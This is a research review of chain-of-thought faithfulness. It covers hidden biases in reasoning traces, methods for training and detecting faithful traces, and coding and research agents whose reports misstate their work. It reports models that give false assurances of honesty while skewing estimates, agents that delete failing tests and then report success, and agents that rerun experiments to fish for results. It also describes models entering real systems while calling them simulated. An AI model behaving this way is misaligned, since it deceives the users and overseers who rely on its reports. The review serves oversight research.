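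In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning traces mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped within a pair. In one pair, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a serious concern when it rejected one application, but said good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the other.

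Across the seven models, the hidden gender biases all favoured women and the hidden racial biases all favoured minority applicants. Some biases had nothing to do with demographics. For instance, two of Google's Gemma models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone.

As with the paired questions about book lengths, only the comparison reveals the problem. Here, though, both traces can be free of false statements, because the ratio is real and a loan officer could reasonably weigh it either way.

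The study can't show how common hidden biases are compared with open ones, because it selected biases that models seldom mentioned in their traces. Many other attributes also shifted decisions, but the models cited them openly. Citation rates also varied between models, with GPT-4.1 citing one race-related attribute in 6% of its traces and Grok 4.1 Fast citing it in 67.5%. The automatic judge that decided whether a trace cited an attribute agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, and when it erred, it tended to miss hidden biases rather than report false ones.

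### A model's own preferences

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looks for influences that come from a model's own values, meaning its general preferences, such as a preference for good outcomes for the world. The experiments still change a detail in the prompt, but it matters only because the model prefers one outcome to another.

In the main test, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. In half of the prompts, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates should have sent the donation to the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and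 Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

In one summarised trace, Claude Opus 4.6 was making an estimate that would help the good cause if it was below 40 million. It started at 54 million and went down to 52.6 million, then to 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It then went down to 41 million and finally answered 36 million. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, by contrast, wrote openly that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

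No single estimate can be shown to be biased, since an unbiased estimate might also land on the good side. Betley and colleagues therefore calculated how many runs must have been biased to produce the overall imbalance, then attributed as much of the bias as possible to the runs whose traces disclosed it most openly. For example, if at least 80 of 100 runs must have been biased and 30 traces contained an admission of adjusting the estimate, then at least 50 biased runs contained no admission. Even on this generous count, a large share of the Claude models' biased runs contained claims that the estimate was accurate and unaffected by the bet.

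The team also compared full and summarised traces for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the summaries made the model look more candid. Some left out its claims of honesty, and some included an admission, absent from the full trace, that the bet had affected the estimate. If the same is true of the older Claude models, Duzan and Cooper Stickland's detection rates for them may be too high.

In one of the tests closer to ordinary use, a user with a job offer asked for research papers on how important it is for work to be interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making a dull job more interesting in 50% of its responses when Anthropic was making the offer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 57.6% of its traces in the first case and 5.1% in the second.

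One experiment applied the same test to checkable work (mathematical proofs) and uncheckable work (replies to general requests). Coding agents picked the best of four answers, which the same model had written but which were labelled as coming from four different models. An unbiased agent would have picked each label 25% of the time. On the proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the answer labelled as coming from an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. It showed a similar preference on the general requests. In the 250 runs examined for each agent on each kind of work, the text shown to the user never mentioned that the labels had influenced the choice.

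So the bias persisted even though the proofs could be checked. The agents may not have checked them carefully, and the four answers may often have been similar in quality, since they all came from one model. The bias disappeared when the team told the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. The team didn't examine the agents' traces in this experiment, so we don't know whether the labels appeared in their reasoning.

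### How far METR's reply reaches

METR argues that a trace can be highly informative even if it doesn't name every influence. Its researchers repeated a hint test that Anthropic had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers. They kept only problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. They also wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others required doing a calculation or solving a riddle.

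METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which a model may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model, which read the problem and the reasoning trace but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which it hadn't.

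These figures are far higher than the 51% that Duzan and Cooper Stickland found for their chains of ownership, partly because METR's standard is easier to meet. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that works out 16 and then 23 counts as showing the main steps, even if it says the answer came from a dream. By the same standard, a trace that followed the ownership chain and then recommended the other airline for its price would pass. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor would count that trace as a miss, because it doesn't give the chain as a reason for the recommendation.

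METR's monitor also recognised 99% of the runs with the easiest clues, which models could use without any written reasoning. The mathematics problems probably explain this result, which seems to contradict the other studies. When a model that can't solve a problem suddenly produces the right number, its trace has an obvious gap. An essay grader influenced by the author's identity can always write a plausible reason for giving a six instead of a seven, so its trace has no such gap. To establish that a model used the clue, METR also needed a right answer that the model couldn't have reached alone, and an essay has no equivalent.

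METR expects complex plans, such as sabotage, to show up in traces, but accepts that simple influences, such as an applicant's membership of a protected group, may not. The hiring and loan results fit that expectation. The reply is therefore convincing for agents that need many steps to do something harmful, whether or not anyone can check their work. It offers little reassurance about an agent that makes thousands of small judgements, each of which a single detail can change.

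Zaman and Srivastava defend incomplete traces differently, arguing that a trace may leave out a hint simply because it has to be selective. They had small models write many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For a model with four billion parameters and a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 traces. But if the traces were independent, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of them would reach about the same figure, and a supervisor normally reads only one trace. For hints in metadata or black squares, writing more traces made little difference.

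### A billboard beside the road

The physical equivalent of a planted influence would be something in the scene that should not affect the movement but does. It could be a billboard or the brand of the car ahead for a driving model, or a sticker on a mug for a robot arm. A researcher would run each simulated scene several times with and without the billboard, keep the scenes in which the manoeuvre changed, and check whether the trace mentioned the billboard as a reason.

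A simulator would make parts of this test easier than they are with text, because it can reproduce a scene exactly except for the billboard and confirm that the original path is still safe and legal. With text, people can disagree about whether an author's learning disability is irrelevant to an essay grade. Other parts would be harder, because a path can shift by a few centimetres for no reason and the researcher would have to decide how large a change counts. The test would also need new details for each task, a limitation that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes for hint tests in general.

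Driving and robotics researchers have mostly not tested for hidden influences. According to Foutter and colleagues, studies that consider faithfulness at all typically check whether the movement is broadly consistent with the explanation. Wu and colleagues similarly define the gap they address as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome. If a car turned left because of a billboard, but its trace announced the turn and attributed it to traffic, it would pass both checks.

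Two driving experiments come closer. In Song and colleagues' experiment, false speed readings changed the path, but a car's speed is relevant to its path. Manalu and colleagues erased only objects that a trace had cited, so they couldn't have found an influence that the trace left out.

The nearest measurements come from models that answer questions about images. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) planted misleading cues in either the picture or the text, and found that models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the picture compared with explicit ones in the text. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), irrelevant visual content lowered accuracy, but only about a quarter of the reasoning traces mentioned it. That figure is a share of traces, not of answers that changed, so it isn't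 directly comparable with the detection rates for text. Still, both results suggest that visual influences on a driving model would often go unmentioned.

To compare driving models fairly with text-only agents, researchers could plant a sentence instead of an object. A passenger's remark that a friend dislikes the road on the left is much like a user's remark about an airline. Even then, the driving model's training could distort the result. Annotated driving traces are supposed to cite lights, lanes and other vehicles, so a model trained on them has probably never seen one in which a casual remark was the reason for a turn. It might leave the remark out of its own trace because it had learned what such traces normally contain. Its detection rate would then be a poor predictor of the rate for a text agent that had learned to reason differently.

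## Training and detection methods tried outside their own domain

If training can teach a driving model to omit a casual remark from its reasoning trace, different training might teach it to include the remark. Researchers have built methods that train models to write more faithful traces, and others that detect unfaithful ones. The most direct test of transfer is to build such a method on one kind of task and try it on another. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this question, but none takes a method from a physical task to a text task whose answers can't be verified. The closest attempt goes from exam questions to everyday moral judgements.

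### Better paths without better reasoning

Driving models such as Alpamayo usually learn from annotated demonstrations first, then go through reinforcement learning that mainly rewards a path close to the human driver's. Foutter and colleagues asked whether this second stage improves the reasoning as well as the path. In their earlier-mentioned comparison of 200 recorded scenes, the annotator judged whether the traces from before and after reinforcement learning differed in substance and whether each trace fitted the image. The team then checked which version had planned the more accurate path.

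Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the reasoning had also improved. But it also improved in scenes where the traces from before and after reinforcement learning both misdescribed the road, and in scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier trace. When the two traces were similar, accuracy along the road improved about equally often whether or not they fitted the scene.

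The team calls the link between reasoning and path inconclusive, which seems right. The 200 scenes are divided into six categories, some of which contain few scenes. A path can also improve without requiring different text. If both traces read "keep lane", the trained model may just follow the bend more closely. The result shows that rewarding the path does not reliably improve the reasoning, but it leaves open whether the path depends on the reasoning.

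### A learned critic as a reward

*When Reasoning Helps Action* corrected Alpamayo's traces without changing the model. Foutter and colleagues instead trained a planner to write more consistent traces, using a second model, Pinocchio, as a critic. Pinocchio has four billion parameters and estimates how likely each of their five pairs, such as the named move and the path, is to be consistent. It learned from 40,000 driving records labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half of the records contained deliberate faults, such as a justification copied from another scene. On held-out records, the critic's accuracy was 87%, averaged over consistent and inconsistent pairs.

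During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward had three equally weighted parts: closeness to the human path, correct format, and the sum of the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities. The logarithm heavily penalises even a single clear contradiction. A pair to which the critic assigns a 90% probability of being consistent lowers the reward by 0.1 points, while a pair at 1% lowers it by 4.6, as much as 4.6 metres of average path error would.

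The planner trained on about 100,000 American scenes. The table shows results on about 20,000 German ones, with Gemini judging consistency.

| Reward after the demonstrations | Traces that pass all five checks | Average distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Match with the annotated reasoning and path | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path and critic | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

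The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between 61.4 and the two figures above it. On American scenes, the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points, so the advantage held in a different country. This is a small change of domain, since the task, cameras and trace format stayed the same.

A larger concern is that Gemini wrote the annotated traces, labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so part of the gain may come from text that happens to suit Gemini. Human annotators checked Gemini's verdicts on 100 records, but these came from the critic's dataset, not from the trained planners.

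The 1.6-fold gain comes from a much smaller test. Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire, a wrong-way vehicle or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes. A planner succeeded if its reasoning and its path both responded to the hazard and agreed with each other. The planner trained with the critic succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, or five scenes against three. A difference of two scenes could easily be chance. Alpamayo also differs from the planner in size and training. The planner trained on path accuracy alone is a fairer comparison, and it also succeeded in three scenes.

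In the separate scores for path and reasoning, the critic-trained planner's path was a suitable response to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its trace clearly identified the hazard and gave a sensible intention in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the planner responded suitably without a clear explanation in the trace, probably because it used the image directly.

### Why consistency cannot certify causal reliance

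Because the converse of Proposition 1 fails, a high consistency score from a critic doesn't show that the action depends on the trace. Using the score as a reward doesn't solve this, because a planner can score equally well by learning to follow its text or by learning to predict from the images which path it will plan and to describe that path in advance.

Consistency can also rise for other reasons. For the planner rewarded only for its path, the share of reasoning traces consistent with that path rose from 27.7% to 43.4%. This is probably because the traces mostly describe what a competent driver would do, so they agree with the path more often as it improves.

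Another reward in the same study comes closer to testing reliance. It is higher when the probability of the planner's path differs more between its own trace and a trace written for a different manoeuvre. A planner that ignored its text would gain nothing from this reward. The resulting planner passed all five checks in 43.9% of scenes, hardly more than the planner rewarded only for its path. It may still have come to rely more on its traces without writing more consistent ones, but the study did not measure this. Overwriting each trained planner's traces and comparing how far the paths move could show whether it did.

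The critic would also need rebuilding for an essay grader, because three of its five checks involve a camera image or a path. The other two check whether the justification follows from the description and whether the decision follows from the justification, and both have counterparts in text.

### Chess claims checked by an engine

A chess engine can replace the learned critic when a trace makes claims about a chess position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 10,000 example traces with a fixed layout. Each example compares three candidate moves, giving any captures or checks, a likely continuation and an estimated chance of winning, and then names the best move. The fixed layout lets a program extract each claim and compare it with the engine's analysis. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models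 for good moves and accurate claims, with more weight on the kinds of claim they were still getting wrong.

For comparison, the team also trained models with a reward for the move alone. Under both rewards, the share of positions where a model found the best move rose from about 21% to about 54%. But the rewards had very different effects on whether a model chose the move its own analysis rated highest.

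| Model and task | Examples only | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

With a reward for the move alone, the Llama model contradicted its own estimates in more than two-thirds of positions. The last row covers the test beyond chess, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and shows how often the final answer matched the conclusion of the working. Checking the arithmetic in each step raised the share of correct steps from 65.8% to 90.5%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 76%.

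Kim and colleagues did not test any chess-trained model on mathematics. They repeated the whole procedure with a different, much smaller model and new checks for arithmetic. This is good evidence that the method works in a second domain, but it doesn't show that a model trained to reason soundly about chess will reason soundly about anything else. Both domains also have steps that a program can check.

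The unchanged accuracy also raises doubt about whether the model's stated estimates affect which move it chooses. Rewarding accurate claims cut the Qwen model's average error in estimating the chance of winning from 0.452 to 0.218. If the model chose its move by comparing those estimates, better estimates should have led to better moves, yet accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 53.6%. The model may choose a move first and then write estimates that favour it. Raising the estimate for a rejected move and letting the model continue would test this.

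### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

A training method for essay graders or advisers would need a reward that doesn't depend on an answer key. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning trace if it lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. To check the prediction, they need only the first model's answer to the changed question.

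In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks she wasn't. The model answers that she was wrong when her opinion is left out, but that she wasn't when it is included. Before training, the trace for the version with her opinion doesn't mention it, so a second model reading that trace would wrongly predict the same answer to both versions. After training, the trace includes an argument that eating the donut was inconsiderate, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," which lets the second model predict the change. The method allows the model to defer to the user as long as the trace reveals that it did.

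When a trace misleads the second model, the first model rewrites it to state the influence, making up to ten attempts. Training then makes successful rewrites more likely and the misleading originals less likely. (In these experiments, an answer key helped to decide which option a planted hint would favour. For a question without a key, researchers could favour the option that the model had not chosen.)

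Hase and Potts score the result much as Duzan and Cooper Stickland did, lowering the detection rate to account for false alarms. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influenced answers that the second model recognised from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. It also worked for kinds of hint not in the training data.

The gains also carried over to other subjects. The team trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, only on the broad MMLU exam, then tested it on three other question sets.

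| Test questions | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (same kind as in training) | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| School science | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Everyday moral judgements | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Medical licensing exams | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The improvement on the new subjects was at least as large as on MMLU. The moral judgements are the closest thing to an unverifiable task in the six studies, because reasonable people can disagree about them. But the dataset still supplies an expected answer, and the model only has to choose between two options, which is much simpler than writing advice or grading an essay from 1 to 10.

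The method failed on hints that argue against an answer, such as a planted comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on hints in favour of an answer raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72%, but training on hints against an answer raised it only from 53% to 57%, even though the model learned its training examples perfectly. This matters for everyday advice because the criticisms of airlines in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's test were also hints against an answer, and their monitor missed most of the influences on everyday choices.

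The gains were also small when the changed questions varied in unpredictable ways, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Prediction accuracy rose by about two points on sentence logic. On everyday moral judgements and legal questions, it improved because the answers were easier to predict, not because the traces were more informative. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on hints and training on these general changes. They suspect the method works best when the model can tell which part of the prompt it needs to explain, which may be harder when that part is an essay's length or tone than when it is a remark from the grader's boss.

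Foutter and colleagues' critic checks whether the trace agrees with the action, while Hase and Potts check whether the trace reveals how the answer would change, which an invented justification is less likely to do. Neither method tests whether the answer causally relies on the trace, since even an accurate admission may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Detectors that fail on wrong answers

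Researchers need labelled traces to test a detector of unfaithful ones. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces by four models on logic, factual, mathematics and biology questions. The experts judged more than 300 of the traces unfaithful. They couldn't observe the models' internal processes, so they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They would probably have labelled a well-argued trace faithful even if it had no effect on the answer.

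Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used these labels to test several kinds of detector separately on correct and wrong answers. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
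|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Effect of deleting steps, read in reverse | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Whether an answer was wrong predicted unfaithfulness at least as well as any automatic metric did. Among traces with wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance. The AI judge still beat chance on these traces, but it did worse than on correct answers. Detectors that work partly by spotting mistakes may therefore work less well on essays, where no grade is clearly wrong.

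In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful traces accompany wrong answers, but the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper give 52%. It is therefore uncertain how strongly unfaithfulness is concentrated in wrong answers.

The deletion metric agreed with the experts' labels only when its scores were reversed. Like Basu and Chakraborty's test, it deletes each step in turn, and it treats a large effect on the answer as a sign of faithful reasoning. But the experts more often labelled traces with large effects unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, whereas a justification built around a given answer fails when a step is removed. Alternatively, the metric and the experts may measure different things. Deleting steps tests whether the answer causally depends on them, while the experts judged whether the reasoning looked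 genuine, so the two could disagree about a trace without either being wrong.

Researchers also create unfaithful traces to give detectors more training examples. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether this training carries over to the expert-labelled traces. They trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed mathematics solutions. For one probe, the unfaithful examples were justifications that the model wrote after being told the answer and instructed to defend it. For another, they were solutions in which the model switched from a wrong answer to one suggested by a user, without mentioning the suggestion.

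The probe trained on instructed justifications did no better than chance on the expert-labelled traces. The probe trained on user suggestions scored 0.75 on new examples of the same kind. On expert-labelled traces with wrong answers, it scored 0.69 at the model's most informative layer and 0.62 on average across layers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the same procedure gave 0.84 on new examples, but on the expert-labelled traces it gave only 0.58 at the most informative layer and 0.48 on average. A Qwen probe trained on logic questions instead of mathematics did transfer, so the right training task seems to depend on the model.

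These results suggest that a detector for essay graders may learn to recognise text written to order if its training examples come from a model told to defend a score of six. Such text could be quite different from the reasoning of a grader influenced by a stray remark.

### New subjects, models and languages

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the performance of six detectors drops when the traces change, using about 15,000 traces based on 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning. Their own detector, also called SIFT, tracks a model's internal activity across layers and steps.

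| What the detector uses | Same kind of trace | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted hints | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Responses to edited traces | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Activity in the final layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Features of outputs and internal activity | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
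| Activity across layers and steps (SIFT) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The paper reports that every existing detector loses at least 0.15, but the change between English and Turkish accounts for much of that. When only the subject changed, the losses ranged from 0.04 for SIFT to 0.24 for the detector based on edited traces, which had been the best on familiar traces. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to calibrate an editing test on one task and reuse it on another.

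The team also trained SIFT on one set of questions at a time. After training on GSM8K, it scored 0.75 on other GSM8K problems, 0.62 on competition mathematics and 0.60 on commonsense questions. Its score fell almost as much on harder mathematics as it did outside mathematics. Both drops are much larger than the 0.04 drop in the main comparison, which may make SIFT look better than it is. SIFT reaches its best reliability figures only by leaving about half of the traces unjudged.

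Mohammad and colleagues conclude that random variation between training runs causes more than 80% of the detectors' instability. Their figures support this for only one of the six detectors, the one based on attention. For the other five, random variation accounts for roughly 30%, and changes in the traces account for the rest. Averaging several training runs would help, but most of the instability would remain.

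They also prove that a detector cannot distinguish between two models that respond identically to every edit it tries, even if only one of them uses its trace. This is almost true by definition, but the limitation is even greater for a critic like Pinocchio, which judges finished traces without trying any edits.

All the questions in this study have known answers, so even its largest losses may understate the losses on essays or advice. Researchers could measure those without an answer key by running a planted-influence test on essays and labeling a trace unfaithful if it omits a remark that shifted the grade. A detector trained on mathematics or driving traces could judge the same essay traces if its only inputs are text or internal activity that both kinds of model produce.

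## Language agents whose work is only partly checkable

A program can check almost nothing about an essay grade. Most of the work that companies give to language agents is partly checkable, because the agent also opens files, runs programs and searches databases, and its software logs each action. A program can use the log to check which file the agent opened, what a tool returned and whether a test passed, but not why the agent preferred one plan to another.

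### Sorting the statements in one run

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a hotel's booking page, which rejects 29 February. The agent opens two files, edits one, runs the tests and reports back. The table sorts seven invented statements from its reasoning trace and report.

| Statement | Group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the booking code and the date code." | Checkable | Log of opened files |
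| "One of the 12 tests fails." | Checkable | Test output |
| "The error comes from the date code." | Checkable | Undo the edit and run the tests again |
| "All 12 tests pass now." | Checkable | Test output |
| "The page now accepts every valid date." | Checkable, but not from this log | The log covers only the dates that the tests tried |
| "A rewrite is cleaner than a patch." | Uncheckable | Judgement |
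| "I chose the rewrite because it is cleaner." | Uncheckable | Experiment on the model |

The last two statements are uncheckable for different reasons. Two good programmers may disagree about whether the rewrite is cleaner. Cleanliness either was or wasn't the agent's reason, but no log records which. In open-ended coding, Duzan and Cooper Stickland could test such reasons only by planting a remark and seeing whether it changed the agent's choice. An agent could also put more of its reasoning in checkable form, as Wang proposes for social simulations, though it might still decide for other reasons.

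The agent could fail in three ways in this run. It has a false belief if it thinks the 12 tests cover 29 February when none does. It writes a misleading report if it deletes the failing test and tells the user that every test passes. Its trace is unfaithful if the user's complaint about the previous programmer led it to choose the rewrite, but the trace gives cleaner code as the reason.

Logs are most useful against misleading reports, because they record the deletion. They can also show that a statement about the tests is false, but not whether the agent believed it. Logs alone can't reveal an unfaithful trace, since the agent would have taken the same actions for the stated reason as for the real one.

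### Quizzing an agent about its world

One way to look for false beliefs is to question the agent after it has finished. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, using a method called Task2Quiz. They built 30 text games, each with 3 to 20 rooms, in which an agent types commands to do things such as open a box or walk east. The agent first attempts a set of tasks chosen to lead it to as many of the reachable rooms and objects as possible. It then takes a quiz on where objects are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and what is locked or open.

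There were 224 tasks and 1,967 questions, and the answers came from the game's records. If an agent never entered the kitchen, a question about the apple in the kitchen counted as unanswerable for that agent.

Some agents kept the full history of their commands and the game's replies. Others used memory systems, such as Mem0 and A-MEM, which store notes and retrieve them later.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
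|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, full history | 69% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, full history | 64% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Mem0 | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B, full history | 34% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, A-MEM | 18% | 60% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that task completion is a poor proxy for understanding the environment. That is probably right, but the scoring may exaggerate how much the two differ. An agent that fails most of its tasks tends to see less of the environment, so "unanswerable" is the correct response to more of the questions it is asked. A model that readily gives that response could score well with little information about the environment.

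The agents did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 answered 36% of these questions correctly, compared with 63% of those about locations. The paper attributes this to a lack of exploration. But the scoring isn't supposed to penalize agents for what they never saw, so a lack of exploration shouldn't lower the score by itself. Either the agents lost track of what they had seen, or they gave definite answers about things they had never examined. The second possibility would concern a supervisor more, because an agent with the same habit could put unsupported claims in a work report.

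The quiz adds known correct answers for facts that the trace may never mention. However, an agent with its full history can look up an answer during the quiz, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the fact when it acted. For example, it might open a chest by trying every key and only then learn which one fits.

### Reading a map before and after the reasoning

Another approach is to read the model's internal activity while it works. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a maze drawn in text characters. The model could see the whole maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

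The probe identified about 75% of squares correctly from activity recorded just before the model's reasoning trace and about 60% from activity recorded just after it. A second probe, which predicted the model's moves, got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the trace and 66.5% after it. Guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from a broad map and towards choosing the next move.

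The change in the second probe's accuracy suggests that the model often hadn't chosen its move before it began writing. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model might have encoded an early choice in a form the probe couldn't detect.

The decoded map can also help separate a false belief from bad planning. If the model steps away from the real goal but towards the place where its internal map puts the goal, the error comes from the map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Some of these would match by chance, because there are only four directions and the decoded map is blurred. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map in nearly every condition. On mazes 11 squares wide, for example, 84% of moves were right in the real maze and 77% on the decoded map. So some of the map's errors probably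 come from the probe rather than the model.

Preliminary editing experiments give another reason for caution. Changing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, did not change the model's moves. To change the moves, the researchers had to edit all layers at once, and at different positions. A probe can therefore find information that the model isn't using at that point.

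In some mazes, the researchers also placed a key that opened nothing, which is close to a planted influence. The model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Checking whether the model gave the key as a reason in its traces would be a text version of the billboard test, with a known best route to compare against.

### Reports that claim more than the work

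Unlike games and mazes, which have complete records, agents' work usually leaves only a log and a report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether agents could invent a new way to train language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

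Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol left them out. Both also barely acknowledged earlier methods in their write-ups, even where their reasoning showed that they had built on them.

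The reruns were visible in the log, but researchers also repeat runs for good reasons, such as measuring random variation, and only the trace showed what these reruns were for. So the reports were misleading even though the traces were informative, at least on this point. Young found a similar gap between traces and final answers on exam questions. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently, and the experiment covered only one research problem.

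The same combination occurs in ordinary coding. In one example from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an agent wrote in its trace that it had removed a failing test, then reported, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. The study, by the research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge to look for severe overselling in real coding sessions. The judge found it in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff.

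*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports much higher rates than Transluce does. Agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. That implies misleading reports in roughly 40% to 65% of all runs. Transluce's figures are probably lower in part because Zhang counted only flagrant or consequential cases in everyday use, while the overclaiming study built scenarios around required reading and counted silence about an unread file. Neither study's rate is a good forecast for the other's setting.

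However, an omission from an agent's report is a poor sign of trouble by itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the reports referred to only 9.4% of the logged actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so most omissions were inevitable. In sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher. An omission matters when the missing information would change the user's decision, for example if the agent deleted a test.

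A report can also mislead when the agent really took every action it lists. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this to reports that claim a broader outcome than the actions establish. (The paper uses "unfaithful" for a report that doesn't match the record, not for a trace that doesn't match the process.) In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, and filtered the output down to a line saying that the linter had checked 236 files. That line shows that the linter ran, but not what it found. The paper recommends that reports state what each action establishes and list the checks still to be done. This would help with the claim about "every valid date" on the booking page, but not with the claim about why the agent chose a rewrite.

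### Stated beliefs in Anthropic's incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined runs in which the trace contained a false statement despite plenty of contrary evidence in the log. Claude models were taking security tests and had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they entered other organisations' systems. The models kept describing their surroundings as simulated in their traces, so Anthropic first reported in July that they appeared to have believed this. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

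Much of the new evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from its run, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its trace from the original run, the model clearly treated only 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the system was real for the rest. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the copies were asked directly and had not seen the prompt telling the model it was offline. But a careful agent would have trusted that prompt less as the contrary evidence accumulated.

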